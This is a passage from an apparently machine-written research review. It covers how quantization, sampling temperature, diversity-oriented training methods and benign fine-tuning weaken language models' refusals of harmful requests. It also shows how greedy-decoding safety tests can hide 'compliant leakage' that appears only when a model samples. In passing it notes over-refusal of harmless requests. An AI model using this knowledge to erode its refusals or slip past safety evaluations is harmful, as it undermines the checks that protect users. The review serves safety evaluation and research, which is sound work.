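People who run quantized models usually also sample at a temperature above zero, so the effects of the two changes might add up. In Kaya's sampled runs, sampling seemed to matter about as much as rounding for individual answers to started requests. At a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the original Llama received different labels on 18.9% of prompts, compared with 19.4% for a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%.

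In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families with 16-bit weights, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged the safety of about 322,000 responses from 161 combinations of model, weight format and temperature.

In seven of the nine models, rounding weights to 4 bits did not raise the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The clearest damage was in SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, where the share rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Raising the temperature instead made vulnerable models much less consistent from one response to the next, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. In these models, a measure of changed decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1.

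Prasad and Pal computed an index that compares the effect of making both changes with the effects of making each alone. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, which means the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

One would expect a different result for firm refusals. If rounding cuts the refusal's lead from 4 to 3 in the example with two openings, greedy decoding still refuses, so rounding alone has no effect. At temperature 1, the original model complies 1.8% of the time and the rounded model 4.7%, so the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones. But if the refusal leads by only 0.5 and rounding reverses that lead, compliance rises from 0% to 100% under greedy decoding and only from 38% to 62% at temperature 1. The combined effect is then far smaller than the sum of the separate ones. The measurements look more like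 this second case, perhaps because most of the answers that changed were to borderline requests. Another likely reason is that rounding did little harm in most of the models, so there was little for a higher temperature to amplify.

Rounding can also act a little like a temperature change. *TempQuant* (2026) points out that it can make a model's next-token probabilities flatter or more concentrated than the user intended. Choosing a new temperature and top-p for the quantized model, or a new temperature for every token, removed much of the difference. These adjustments were meant to restore accuracy, so it is unknown whether they would also restore refusals.

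### Audits that found larger losses

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much more damage. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar looked for copies that a developer might approve by mistake because their text quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points, even though their refusal rate fell by at least 10. Seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ met this definition. Their refusal rates fell by 12 points (Mistral-7B with GPTQ) to 68 points (Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ).

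The largest of these losses may not mean that harmful answers rose as much. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, a related report with the same figures, attributes the apparent quality gains of the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B to degenerate, repetitive output. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 responses, and every copy classed as dangerous stayed in that category. However, both judges could label a response only as refusal or compliance, not as incoherent.

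The same problem could explain part of the disagreement with Prasad and Pal. They counted harmful requests that succeeded, so broken text would look safe, while Kadadekar counted refusals, so the same text would look unsafe. Most of the difference can't be settled without reading the answers.

The studies differ even on the same model and method. With AWQ, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by 22.7 points in Kadadekar's tests, but the model showed no significant change in Kaya's. The studies used different prompts and different software to make the copies. Two programs that implement AWQ can produce different rounding errors, and Kaya's experiment suggests that this alone could change the result. The two studies agree more closely on Q4_K_M. It changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's six models, though one of the copies still failed the study's wider safety checks.

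Kadadekar also found a possible warning sign in the wording of refusals. Copies that refused less tended to write longer refusals with more varied openings. An index built from four such features flagged all ten copies in or near the dangerous category and cleared about two-thirds of the rest. But Kadadekar set the index's weights and cutoffs on these same copies, so it would need recalibration elsewhere. More varied refusals aren't always a bad sign, since Howard and colleagues found that a higher temperature made refusals much more varied but removed few of them.

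Some large safety losses attributed to quantization come from steps that accompany the rounding. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four quantization methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization. Three of the methods tune the model on example data as they quantize it. Even when that data was ten harmless conversations, the 4-bit models answered between 16.9% and 42.3% of the harmful requests.

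The 8-bit versions did almost as badly, answering 15.1% to 41.7%, less than two percentage points below the 4-bit versions. The tuning is therefore more likely than the rounding to be the main cause. The steps between allowed values are much finer at 8 bits, so if rounding were the main cause, moving from 4 bits to 8 should have removed most of the damage.

Chen and colleagues tested the fourth method, AWQ, with altered sampling settings. At the high temperature they used, the original model already answered 29.8% of the harmful requests. The 4-bit model answered 42.4%, so rounding added about 13 points. The 8-bit version added 9 points, a surprisingly large effect for such a small change in the weights. Kaya's 8-bit copies did not show this effect.

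The same rounding can also affect different kinds of unwanted behaviour differently. In one model that *Jagged Robustness* (2026) tested, ordinary 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled by 4.3 points and its rate of deception by 11 points. AWQ lowered the share of harmful requests fulfilled by 3.7 points but raised the deception rate by 2.7. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree and have mostly tested English, so a rounded model that passes those tests may still behave differently in other languages.

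Many systems now also round the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, and this can weaken refusals too. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this in eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 3%. Refusals collapsed at such different numbers of bits across model families that the researchers found no setting that was safe for all of them.

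### Rounding with refusal in mind

Weights can be rounded to the same number of bits in many ways, so a developer could choose a rounding that does less harm to refusal. Most quantization methods instead minimize the change to the network's outputs in general, without prioritizing the few tokens that determine whether an answer begins as a refusal.

Wee and colleagues changed the objective. Their method uses both the aligned model and its base model as references, and before rounding it adjusts the weights to minimise

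$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}\,\|\,p_Q\big) - 0.75\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_Q\big)$$

where $p_Q$ is the adjusted model's distribution over the next token. The first term pulls it towards the aligned model, and the second pushes it away from the base model. To concentrate on what post-training changed, the second term covers only the 500 tokens on which the two references differ most. The adjustment needs no examples of harmful requests, only 128 samples of ordinary text.

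The tests of the new method used a demanding setting that rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, the aligned Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% before rounding, and its base model scored 50.3%. After rounding, the aligned model scored 57.5% with the best existing method and 60.1% with the new one, which had slightly worse perplexity. The gains were under one point for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. Choosing the safe option on a multiple-choice test is different from declining a harmful request, so these scores don't show how many refusals the method preserves.

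## Training a model to give more varied answers

Training for variety alters which answers a model learns from or how much each answer counts. Unlike rounding, it is meant to change the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues, who developed BACo, preferred decoding partly because they expected such training to make models less safe. Most of the evidence on these training methods is diversity and quality scores, so a developer has to infer the effect on refusal largely from how the methods work.

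### Preferring the rare good answer

Preference training reduces variety when the more familiar of two good answers tends to win the comparison. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO objective but changed how they chose the two answers. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), their method, DivPO, uses a rare, high-quality answer as the preferred one and a common, low-quality answer as the rejected one.

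Suppose a model writes many stories about a lighthouse, a reward model scores each one out of 10, and those scoring at least 6 count as good.

| Story | Share of the model's stories | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| The keeper saves a ship, told well | 50% | 8 |
| The keeper saves a ship, told clumsily | 35% | 4 |
| A hotel chain buys the lighthouse | 10% | 7 |
| Repetitive text about lamps | 5% | 1 |

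Pairing the best story with the worst would make the well-told rescue the preferred answer and the text about lamps the rejected one, so training would make the most common story even more common. DivPO first separates the good stories from the poor ones. It then uses the hotel story as the preferred answer, because it is the rarer of the two good ones, and the clumsy rescue as the rejected answer, because it is the more common of the two poor ones. The text about lamps is the rarest of all, but it fails the quality threshold and so can't be the preferred answer. The added variety comes from preferring a story that scores one point below the best available.

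Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, change the weight of each pair instead. They measure how far the preferred answer $y_w$ lies from the other answers to the same prompt and multiply the usual DPO loss by that distance, $\delta_w$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\delta_w \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

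Here $y_l$ is the rejected answer and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the hotel story has a distance of 1.5 and the well-told rescue a distance of 0.5, a pair in which the hotel story is the preferred answer counts three times as much as a pair in which the rescue is. The model still learns from pairs in which a familiar story is preferred, but it learns less from them.

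*Forty Shades of Blue* reran DivPO on Qwen3-8B as a baseline for its own method. On a set of open-ended prompts, the average embedding distance between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.27, and average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 66.2%. When the model reasoned before answering, the distance rose only from 0.14 to 0.20, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.7%. The comparison includes no harmful requests.

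### Changing the loss in supervised fine-tuning

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ for each token of a training answer, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that this training makes answers less varied because the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. Their tempered focal loss, TOFU, addresses both problems.

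To reduce forgetting, TOFU computes the loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, as if the temperature were 0.8. Suppose the model gives two next tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%. The sharpened copy gives them 85% and 15%. If 85% of the training answers use the first token, the copy already matches the data, so the training signals cancel out on average and the model stays at 80% and 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning would have moved it to 85% and 15%. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that an earlier method, GEM, works in the same way. In theory, training with TOFU leads to the same probabilities as ordinary fine-tuning followed by sampling at a temperature of 1.25, but real training stops before reaching that point.

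To stop the model from neglecting rare patterns, TOFU also multiplies each token's training signal by

$$g(p) = (1-p)^3 - 3p(1-p)^2\log p$$

A token that the model already assigns a 90% probability gets a weight of about 0.004, while a token at 10% gets about 1.29, which is more than 300 times as much.

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six general-purpose models on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. One of them, OLMo-2-13B, had only been pretrained. On short everyday prompts, its Self-BLEU score, which is higher for more repetitive wording, rose from 14 to 45 with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 21 with TOFU. A judge model scored the quality of the answers at 4.3 out of 5 with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1 with TOFU. On a test that counts distinct answers out of ten, the average was 6.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and 8.3 with TOFU.

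In a sample of ten jokes, a Mistral model with ordinary fine-tuning told one about a chicken at a séance four times. With TOFU, the jokes were more varied, but some made no sense, including one in which firefighters fight because they have nine lives.

TOFU is also the only method here that was tested directly for refusal. The two models that already had safety training, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, responded to 100 harmful prompts from each of two benchmarks, ten times each at a temperature of 1. The table shows the percentage of responses that were not refusals.

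| Model and benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MaliciousInstruct | 54.4 | 61.9 | 56.8 |
| Phi-4, MaliciousInstruct | 49.3 | 56.7 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 82.2 | 83.4 | 79.5 |
| Phi-4, HarmBench | 79.4 | 82.2 | 81.7 |

Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that TOFU adds no new vulnerability. TOFU's figure is 2 to 3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's in three of the four comparisons, and lower by about as much in the fourth. Without error margins, these differences could reflect a small loss of safety or none.

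The comparison doesn't include the two models before fine-tuning. All the fine-tuned versions failed to refuse about half of one set of harmful prompts and four-fifths of the other, but without the original rates, we can't tell how much of that the fine-tuning caused. The test shows that TOFU is about as safe as ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that TOFU preserves safety. It also counts incoherent answers as failures to refuse and doesn't measure over-refusal.

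Still, the table gives some evidence that more varied answers are not always less safe. GEM's answers were less varied than TOFU's, yet GEM more often failed to refuse in all four rows.

### When ordinary fine-tuning is enough

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always need a new loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same:

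$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

If people give three answers equally often, two random people agree a third of the time. If a model gives the same three answers 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, two of its answers match 66% of the time. The ratio of the model's rate to the human rate is about 2, so the model offers about half as many effective choices as people do. A ratio below 1 would mean that the model's answers are too varied.

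The paper proves that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from people's answers to the model's, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces this divergence, so enough data from the right population must bring the model's variety close to the population's.

The experiments agree with the theory. Before fine-tuning on answers to three large social surveys, three of four small models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, the ratios for all four came close to 1. On programs that people wrote to solve coding problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1, so the same training made some models more varied and others less.

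This result also shows a limit of TOFU. In the earlier example, TOFU left the model with an 80/20 split although the data were split 85/15. Keeping extra variety helps with a narrow dataset such as Alpaca, but it would make the model too varied if the data already represented the right population.

The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the fine-tuning data. A model could match survey respondents perfectly and still have stopped refusing harmful requests. The paper's three experiments don't test for this.

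### Making variety depend on a signal

A model that always gives varied answers is inconvenient for questions with one right answer. The method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, called MoDA, therefore ties variety to a line in the system prompt. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different line such as "You are role 3". The roles have no descriptions. The model earns the reward

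$$r_i = q_i + 100\,g_i \min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2} + \text{penalties}$$

where $q_i$ is a bounded quality score and $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. The diversity term measures the distance to the most similar of the other five answers, so a single odd answer can't earn credit for the whole group. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if a reward model scores the answer above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold depends on how the original model's answers to the same prompt scored. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role. Training then makes answers that beat their group's average more likely.

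With Qwen3-8B, MoDA raised the average embedding distance from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO. It gave 40 different answers in 100 attempts at "Name a shade of blue", while the original model gave about 18. Accuracy on the seven general tests, without a role, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses this accuracy as the quality score for the open-ended prompts, so that score doesn't show that the varied answers themselves were good. On a separate benchmark of creative prompts, answer quality rose from 4.6 to 5.5. When the model reasoned first, variety on that benchmark tripled, but quality fell from 4.9 to 3.4.

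In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) aim to teach a model to give a different good answer in response to each draw of random noise. They first collect several good answers to each prompt. For stories, they sample candidates from eight other models, group them by meaning, and repeatedly pick the candidate that adds the most groups not yet covered. During both training and use, they add a little Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the special tokens in the prompt.

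On story prompts, PRISM raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's diversity score from 30.2 to 41.4 and its quality score from 36.1 to 51.0 out of 100. Ordinary fine-tuning reached a diversity of 30.9 and a quality of 43.7, and Verbalized Sampling reached 42.1 and 42.3. Training on the selected answers without noise gave a diversity of 40.1 and a quality of 41.8, so most of the gain in diversity came from the selected answers, and the noise mainly improved quality.

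It is unclear why the noise helps. The noise is drawn independently of the answer during training, so it carries no information about which answer comes next. With two equally good answers, a model that ignores the noise and gives each a 50% probability has an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses the noise to favour one answer by 90% to 10% has an average loss of 1.20, because the training target is the other answer half the time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the noise is an optimum of their objective and rely on experiments to show that the model uses it.

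The third kind of signal is a short plan that the model writes for itself. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters from scratch on documents with tags for topic, location, people and so on. In post-training, each example consisted of a prompt, the tags that described its answer, and the answer. The model learned from the answers, but the researchers excluded almost all of the tags from the loss. Its choice of tags therefore stayed close to what it had learned in pretraining, while its way of answering changed. In symbols, the aim is

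$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

where $R$ is the pretrained distribution over tags $z$, and $Q$ is the post-trained way of writing an answer with those tags. When someone asks for a story, the model might first write tags for Baghdad and a man named Mir Hussein, and then a story that includes him. The user sees only the story.

The researchers measured the variety of stories as the average entropy of eight features, including genre, location and the main character's name. For the largest model, this entropy was 8.56 after ordinary pretraining, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with tags, so the method prevented about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was practically the same (62.3% compared with 62.4%). When the model skipped the tags in its answers, the entropy was only 7.01.

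Adding tags only in post-training recovered much less variety, so a developer can't simply apply this method to an existing model. Labelling the pretraining text also took about three days on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

The next table compares how varied the answers are with and without each method. For TOFU and the tags, "without" means ordinary fine-tuning. For the others, it means the model before the new training.

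| Method | What changes in training | Variety without and with the method | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Choice of preference pairs | Embedding distance: 0.13, 0.27 | None in the comparison with MoDA |
| TOFU | Loss for each token | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied): 45, 21 | Refusal, compared only with other fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Data | Collision ratio: 1.6 to 2.9 in three models, about 1 | None in the three experiments |
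| MoDA | Reward, with numbered roles | Embedding distance: 0.13, 0.48 | None |
| PRISM | Data, with noise in the prompt | Diversity score: 30.2, 41.4 | None in the main experiments |
| Tags | Pretraining and post-training | Entropy: 6.88, 8.30 | None |

### Which designs put refusal at more risk

Since only TOFU has a measured refusal rate, the comparison that follows is inference from the designs.

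Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, so the training data are the first thing to check. PRISM's story models started as aligned models and were trained on 10,000 writing prompts. The objective had no term to keep them near their starting point, so nothing in the training would have corrected a drift away from refusing. This makes PRISM look like one of the riskier designs, at least in its story version.

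TOFU's loss could strengthen or weaken refusals, depending on the starting model. It should help an aligned model keep its existing refusals, because it reduces forgetting. But it could make new refusals less reliable. Once a model assigns 90% probability to the first token of a refusal, TOFU almost stops training on that token, whereas a reliable refusal may need 99.9%.

MoDA took 8,000 of its 10,000 prompts at random from the Tulu 3 fine-tuning collection. Springer and colleagues report that about 100,000 of that collection's 939,344 examples come from two safety datasets, so MoDA's sample probably contained about 850 safety prompts. MoDA uses only the prompts, not the refusals that come with them, so what the model learns from those prompts depends on the reward model.

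Suppose five of MoDA's six answers to a harmful request are similar refusals and the sixth complies. Because the refusals are similar, each earns a diversity reward of perhaps 5, while the compliant answer could earn 35. If the reward model scores the compliant answer above the threshold, its reward is 2.2 standard deviations above the group's average, and training makes it more likely. If the score is below the threshold, the compliant answer earns no diversity reward and is 2.2 standard deviations below the average. These figures leave out the much smaller quality term and the penalties. The same training could therefore strengthen or remove refusal, depending on how the reward model scores the compliant answer.

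DivPO has the same weakness. If its reward model rates refusals as good and compliance as poor, the preferred answer in a training pair is an unusually worded refusal and the rejected answer is a compliant one. Training on such pairs would make refusals firmer and more varied. If the reward model measures only helpfulness, the preferred answer could be the compliant one and the rejected answer the stock refusal.

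A penalty for moving away from the aligned model should limit such damage if it is strong enough. DPO includes one through its β parameter. MoDA's KL penalty has a coefficient of only 0.01. If refusal of a request fell from 99% to 50%, the KL divergence would be about 1.6, so the penalty would be about 0.016. That is much smaller than a reward of two standard deviations, so the penalty probably wouldn't preserve a refusal that the diversity reward discouraged.

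Training a model to vary its answers only when the prompt includes a role might protect ordinary use better. When *Forty Shades of Blue* trained a version for diversity alone, its accuracy fell to 10.7% with a role in the prompt but stayed at 61.1% without one. Damage to refusal might also be limited to prompts with a role. But all the roles share one set of weights, and the full method changed accuracy by ten points even without a role, so a developer would need to test refusal with and without one. The paper warns that more varied answers could include unsafe ones and suggests adding safeguards to the diverse mode.

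Turning off PRISM's noise would not restore the aligned model. Without the noise, the trained model still scored 37.7 for diversity, about two-thirds of the way from the original 30.2 to the full 41.4. Turning the noise on may carry its own risk, because the special tokens in a chat prompt usually include the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which restored refusals in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Noise on that marker could make the model refuse in some answers and not in others.

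Training with tags might weaken refusal even though the training data contain many safety examples. Those examples pair harmful requests with tags that describe a refusal, but the finished model chooses tags much as a pretrained model would, and web pages on dangerous subjects are seldom refusals. That choice of what to write about is part of what safety training needs to change. Suppose the model writes refusal-like tags for 20% of harmful requests, then refuses 99% of the time after those tags and 60% of the time after others. It would refuse 68% of harmful requests overall.

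## What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusal

Warnings that diversity training could weaken refusal rest mostly on studies of ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an aligned model on new examples to improve it at some task. In many of these studies, the model refused less after training, even though the examples were harmless. The loss ranges from nothing measurable to most of a model's refusals, depending on the conditions.

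### Harmless data and fewer refusals

The best-known evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. Each run went through the data once, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings. Before and after training, the models answered 330 harmful instructions at temperature 0, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

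| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The rates before fine-tuning differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama gave fully harmful answers to 53 of 330 requests, up from one. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got harmful answers more often than others. Deliberate attacks that fine-tuned on harmful examples did far more damage than fine-tuning on any of the harmless datasets.

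Later studies differ on how much refusal harmless data removes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that 100 harmless examples could raise the rate of harmful answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found almost no change in refusal with similar data. They trained three aligned Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The average harm score on plainly harmful requests was then between 1.00 and 1.13, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

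The disagreement is probably due in part to the training method. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, and Guo and colleagues found that LoRA limits the early damage. The models' earlier safety training may also matter. The model that Guo and colleagues examined most closely had learned to refuse from a dataset called Align-10k, whereas Wang and colleagues used models that the developers had aligned themselves before release.

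Guo and colleagues tested the idea that a few unusual examples cause the damage by pushing the weights in the opposite direction from safety training. The examples that conflicted most with safety training, those that conflicted least, and a random selection all did similar damage. Wang and colleagues argue that the content of the data is a poor guide to its effect, because the effect depends on whether training makes the model refuse less and answer more in general.

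Fine-tuning on harmless data can even make a model refuse more. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless examples from English into eight other languages and used them to train six small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, evaluating 357 models in all. After training in most of the languages, Gemma-3-1B complied with harmful requests far more often, in many cases about twice as often. Qwen3-0.6B complied with them less often after training in any language except Chinese, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have become a worse model.

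A safety test in one language could miss damage that showed up in another. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as it had before. But when tested in English, versions of the model trained in other languages generally complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. Changes in general ability didn't reliably predict changes in safety either.

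### Five seeds and two temperatures

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of such a result is due to chance, using Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They took 14,624 examples each from versions of Alpaca and Dolly without safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, and they saved a checkpoint after each epoch, for a total of 100. A control experiment added 50 more.

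The checkpoints responded to the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The harm score is the share of responses that a judge model classified as giving substantial help with the request.

Fine-tuning raised the harm score substantially for both models and both datasets. Training beyond the first epoch raised it further or left it at the higher level. Changing only the random seed also changed the score, most of all for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where it ranged from 73% to 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Repeated tests of a single checkpoint at temperature 0.7 also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. A developer who compares two training methods with one run each could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

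For the Llama-based models, the average harm score was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0. The ranges for the five seeds overlapped considerably, so the result might have been the opposite with only one seed. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral-based models.

The sampled runs also used min-p with a cutoff of 0.1, which may have hidden some of the effect. In the earlier example with two openings, min-p applied after a temperature of 0.7 removes the compliant opening when the refusal leads by more than $0.7\ln 10$, or about 1.6, in logits. Fine-tuning could therefore reduce the lead from 4 to 2 without changing which opening is sampled. This makes the Mistral result weak evidence about higher temperatures or sampling without truncation.

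A more serious doubt is whether the two models had been instruction-tuned. Fraser and colleagues say they had, but the download links in their paper lead to the pretrained versions. If they used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and some of the increase in harm would come from learning to follow instructions in general. The results on seeds and temperature would still be useful for measuring safety, but the study would be much weaker evidence that fine-tuning removes trained refusals.

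Fraser and colleagues also measured how toxic a model's answers were when it complied with requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average and more variable. Llama complied more often after training, but the average toxicity of its answers changed less than Mistral's, a difference that a harm score based only on compliance would not show.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and its harm score fell. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training, and the service's log lists a safety evaluation. The large safety losses seen in GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 may therefore not occur in newer models fine-tuned through such a service.

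### Training a model on its own answers

The 50 extra checkpoints come from an experiment that separates the effect of new content from the effect of updating the weights. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on its own answers, again with five seeds and five epochs.

The harm scores were much lower than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was safer after one epoch than before training, and only slightly less safe by the end. More than a thousand weight updates did little harm to the model's safety when the text was already familiar to it.

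The arithmetic of fine-tuning suggests why. As in the TOFU example, the training signals cancel out on average when the training answers match the probabilities the model already gives, as the model's own answers do when sampled at temperature 1. Another writer's answers don't match those probabilities, so training on them shifts the model toward that writer in every way the two differ, including how an answer begins.

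"New content" covers new facts, a new style and a new format, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It is also unclear whether the models had safety training. If a model was only pretrained, its own answers would often be poor examples of following instructions. Training on them would teach it little about following harmful instructions, so the harm score would stay low for a reason unrelated to preserving refusals. Repeating the control on a model that clearly had safety training would settle this second doubt.

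### Losses that greedy decoding hides

*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, a paper at ICML 2026, describes a loss of safety that many tests would miss. It examines Booster, a defence that prepares a model to resist later fine-tuning on harmful data. After such fine-tuning, the defended model looked safe under greedy decoding but often gave harmful answers when it sampled. Probability had moved from refusal tokens to compliant ones, but the most probable token was still a refusal. The paper calls this compliant leakage.

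The example with two openings shows how large the hidden loss can be. Before fine-tuning, the refusal's logit is 4 higher than the compliant opening's. The table shows the probability of compliance without truncation as fine-tuning reduces that gap.

| Refusal's lead | Greedy decoding | One answer, temperature 0.7 | One answer, temperature 1 | At least one of ten, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
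| 4 | 0% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 17% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.4% | 11.9% | 72% |
| 1 | 0% | 19.3% | 26.9% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 42.9% | 45.0% | 99.7% |
| −0.2 | 100% | 57.1% | 55.0% | over 99.9% |

With greedy decoding, compliance is 0% in each of the first four rows, although the chance of compliance at temperature 1 rises from 1.8% to 45%. Between the last two rows, greedy compliance jumps from 0% to 100%, a sudden collapse in safety like the one seen at the edge of the safety basin.

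A developer with access to the logits can find this leakage without sampling, by checking how much probability the model assigns to refusal at the first token. In the example, by the time the lead has shrunk to 0.2, the KL divergence of the new first-token distribution from the old one is about 1.1, which is a large shift given that the greedy answer is still the same.

The Booster paper concerns harmful training data, so it doesn't establish that harmless data cause the same leakage. Guo and colleagues provide some related evidence. They converted a model's internal state after each layer into token scores, to see which opening the model favoured at that point. After training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the later layers, but those of compliant tokens rose earlier and ended higher. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase could halve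 the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. The refusal signal was therefore still present, but weaker than the signal for compliance. Since training changes probabilities gradually, the model probably went through a stage when greedy decoding would still have produced a refusal.

Greedy decoding and sampling sometimes give similar results. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on data altered to plant biases. The biases appeared in 38.4% of cases under greedy decoding and 38.9% with sampling at temperature 0.7. But planting a bias means training the model directly to produce the unwanted text, which readily makes that text the top choice. Leakage, where sampling produces unwanted text that greedy decoding doesn't, is more of a concern when fine-tuning raises the probability of that text only partway, as a side effect.

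*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that academic benchmarks commonly use greedy decoding, though chat services usually sample. Qi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in their 2023 tests, so their figures miss any rise in the probability of a harmful answer that was too small to change the most likely token. With ordinary sampling, the drop in refusals could have been larger.

### One refusal sentence or ten styles

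The variety of a model's refusals may affect how easily fine-tuning removes them. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* offers a theory of why. Let $S$ be the probability that a model gives a safe answer. In the simplest case, with answers of one token and no spillover from one answer to another, a small step of supervised fine-tuning changes $S$ in proportion to

$$S(1-S)\Big[\,\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_a p(a)\,\big(\pi^+(a)-\pi^-(a)\big)}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\,C^+ + (1-S)\,C^-}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

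Here $p$ is the distribution of the training answers, and $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the model's distributions over safe and unsafe answers. $C^+$ and $C^-$ are the collision probabilities of $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, which are higher when answers repeat more often. The driving force comes from the new data. The rebound force arises because fine-tuning has to lower the probability of what the model currently predicts to raise the probability of other answers.

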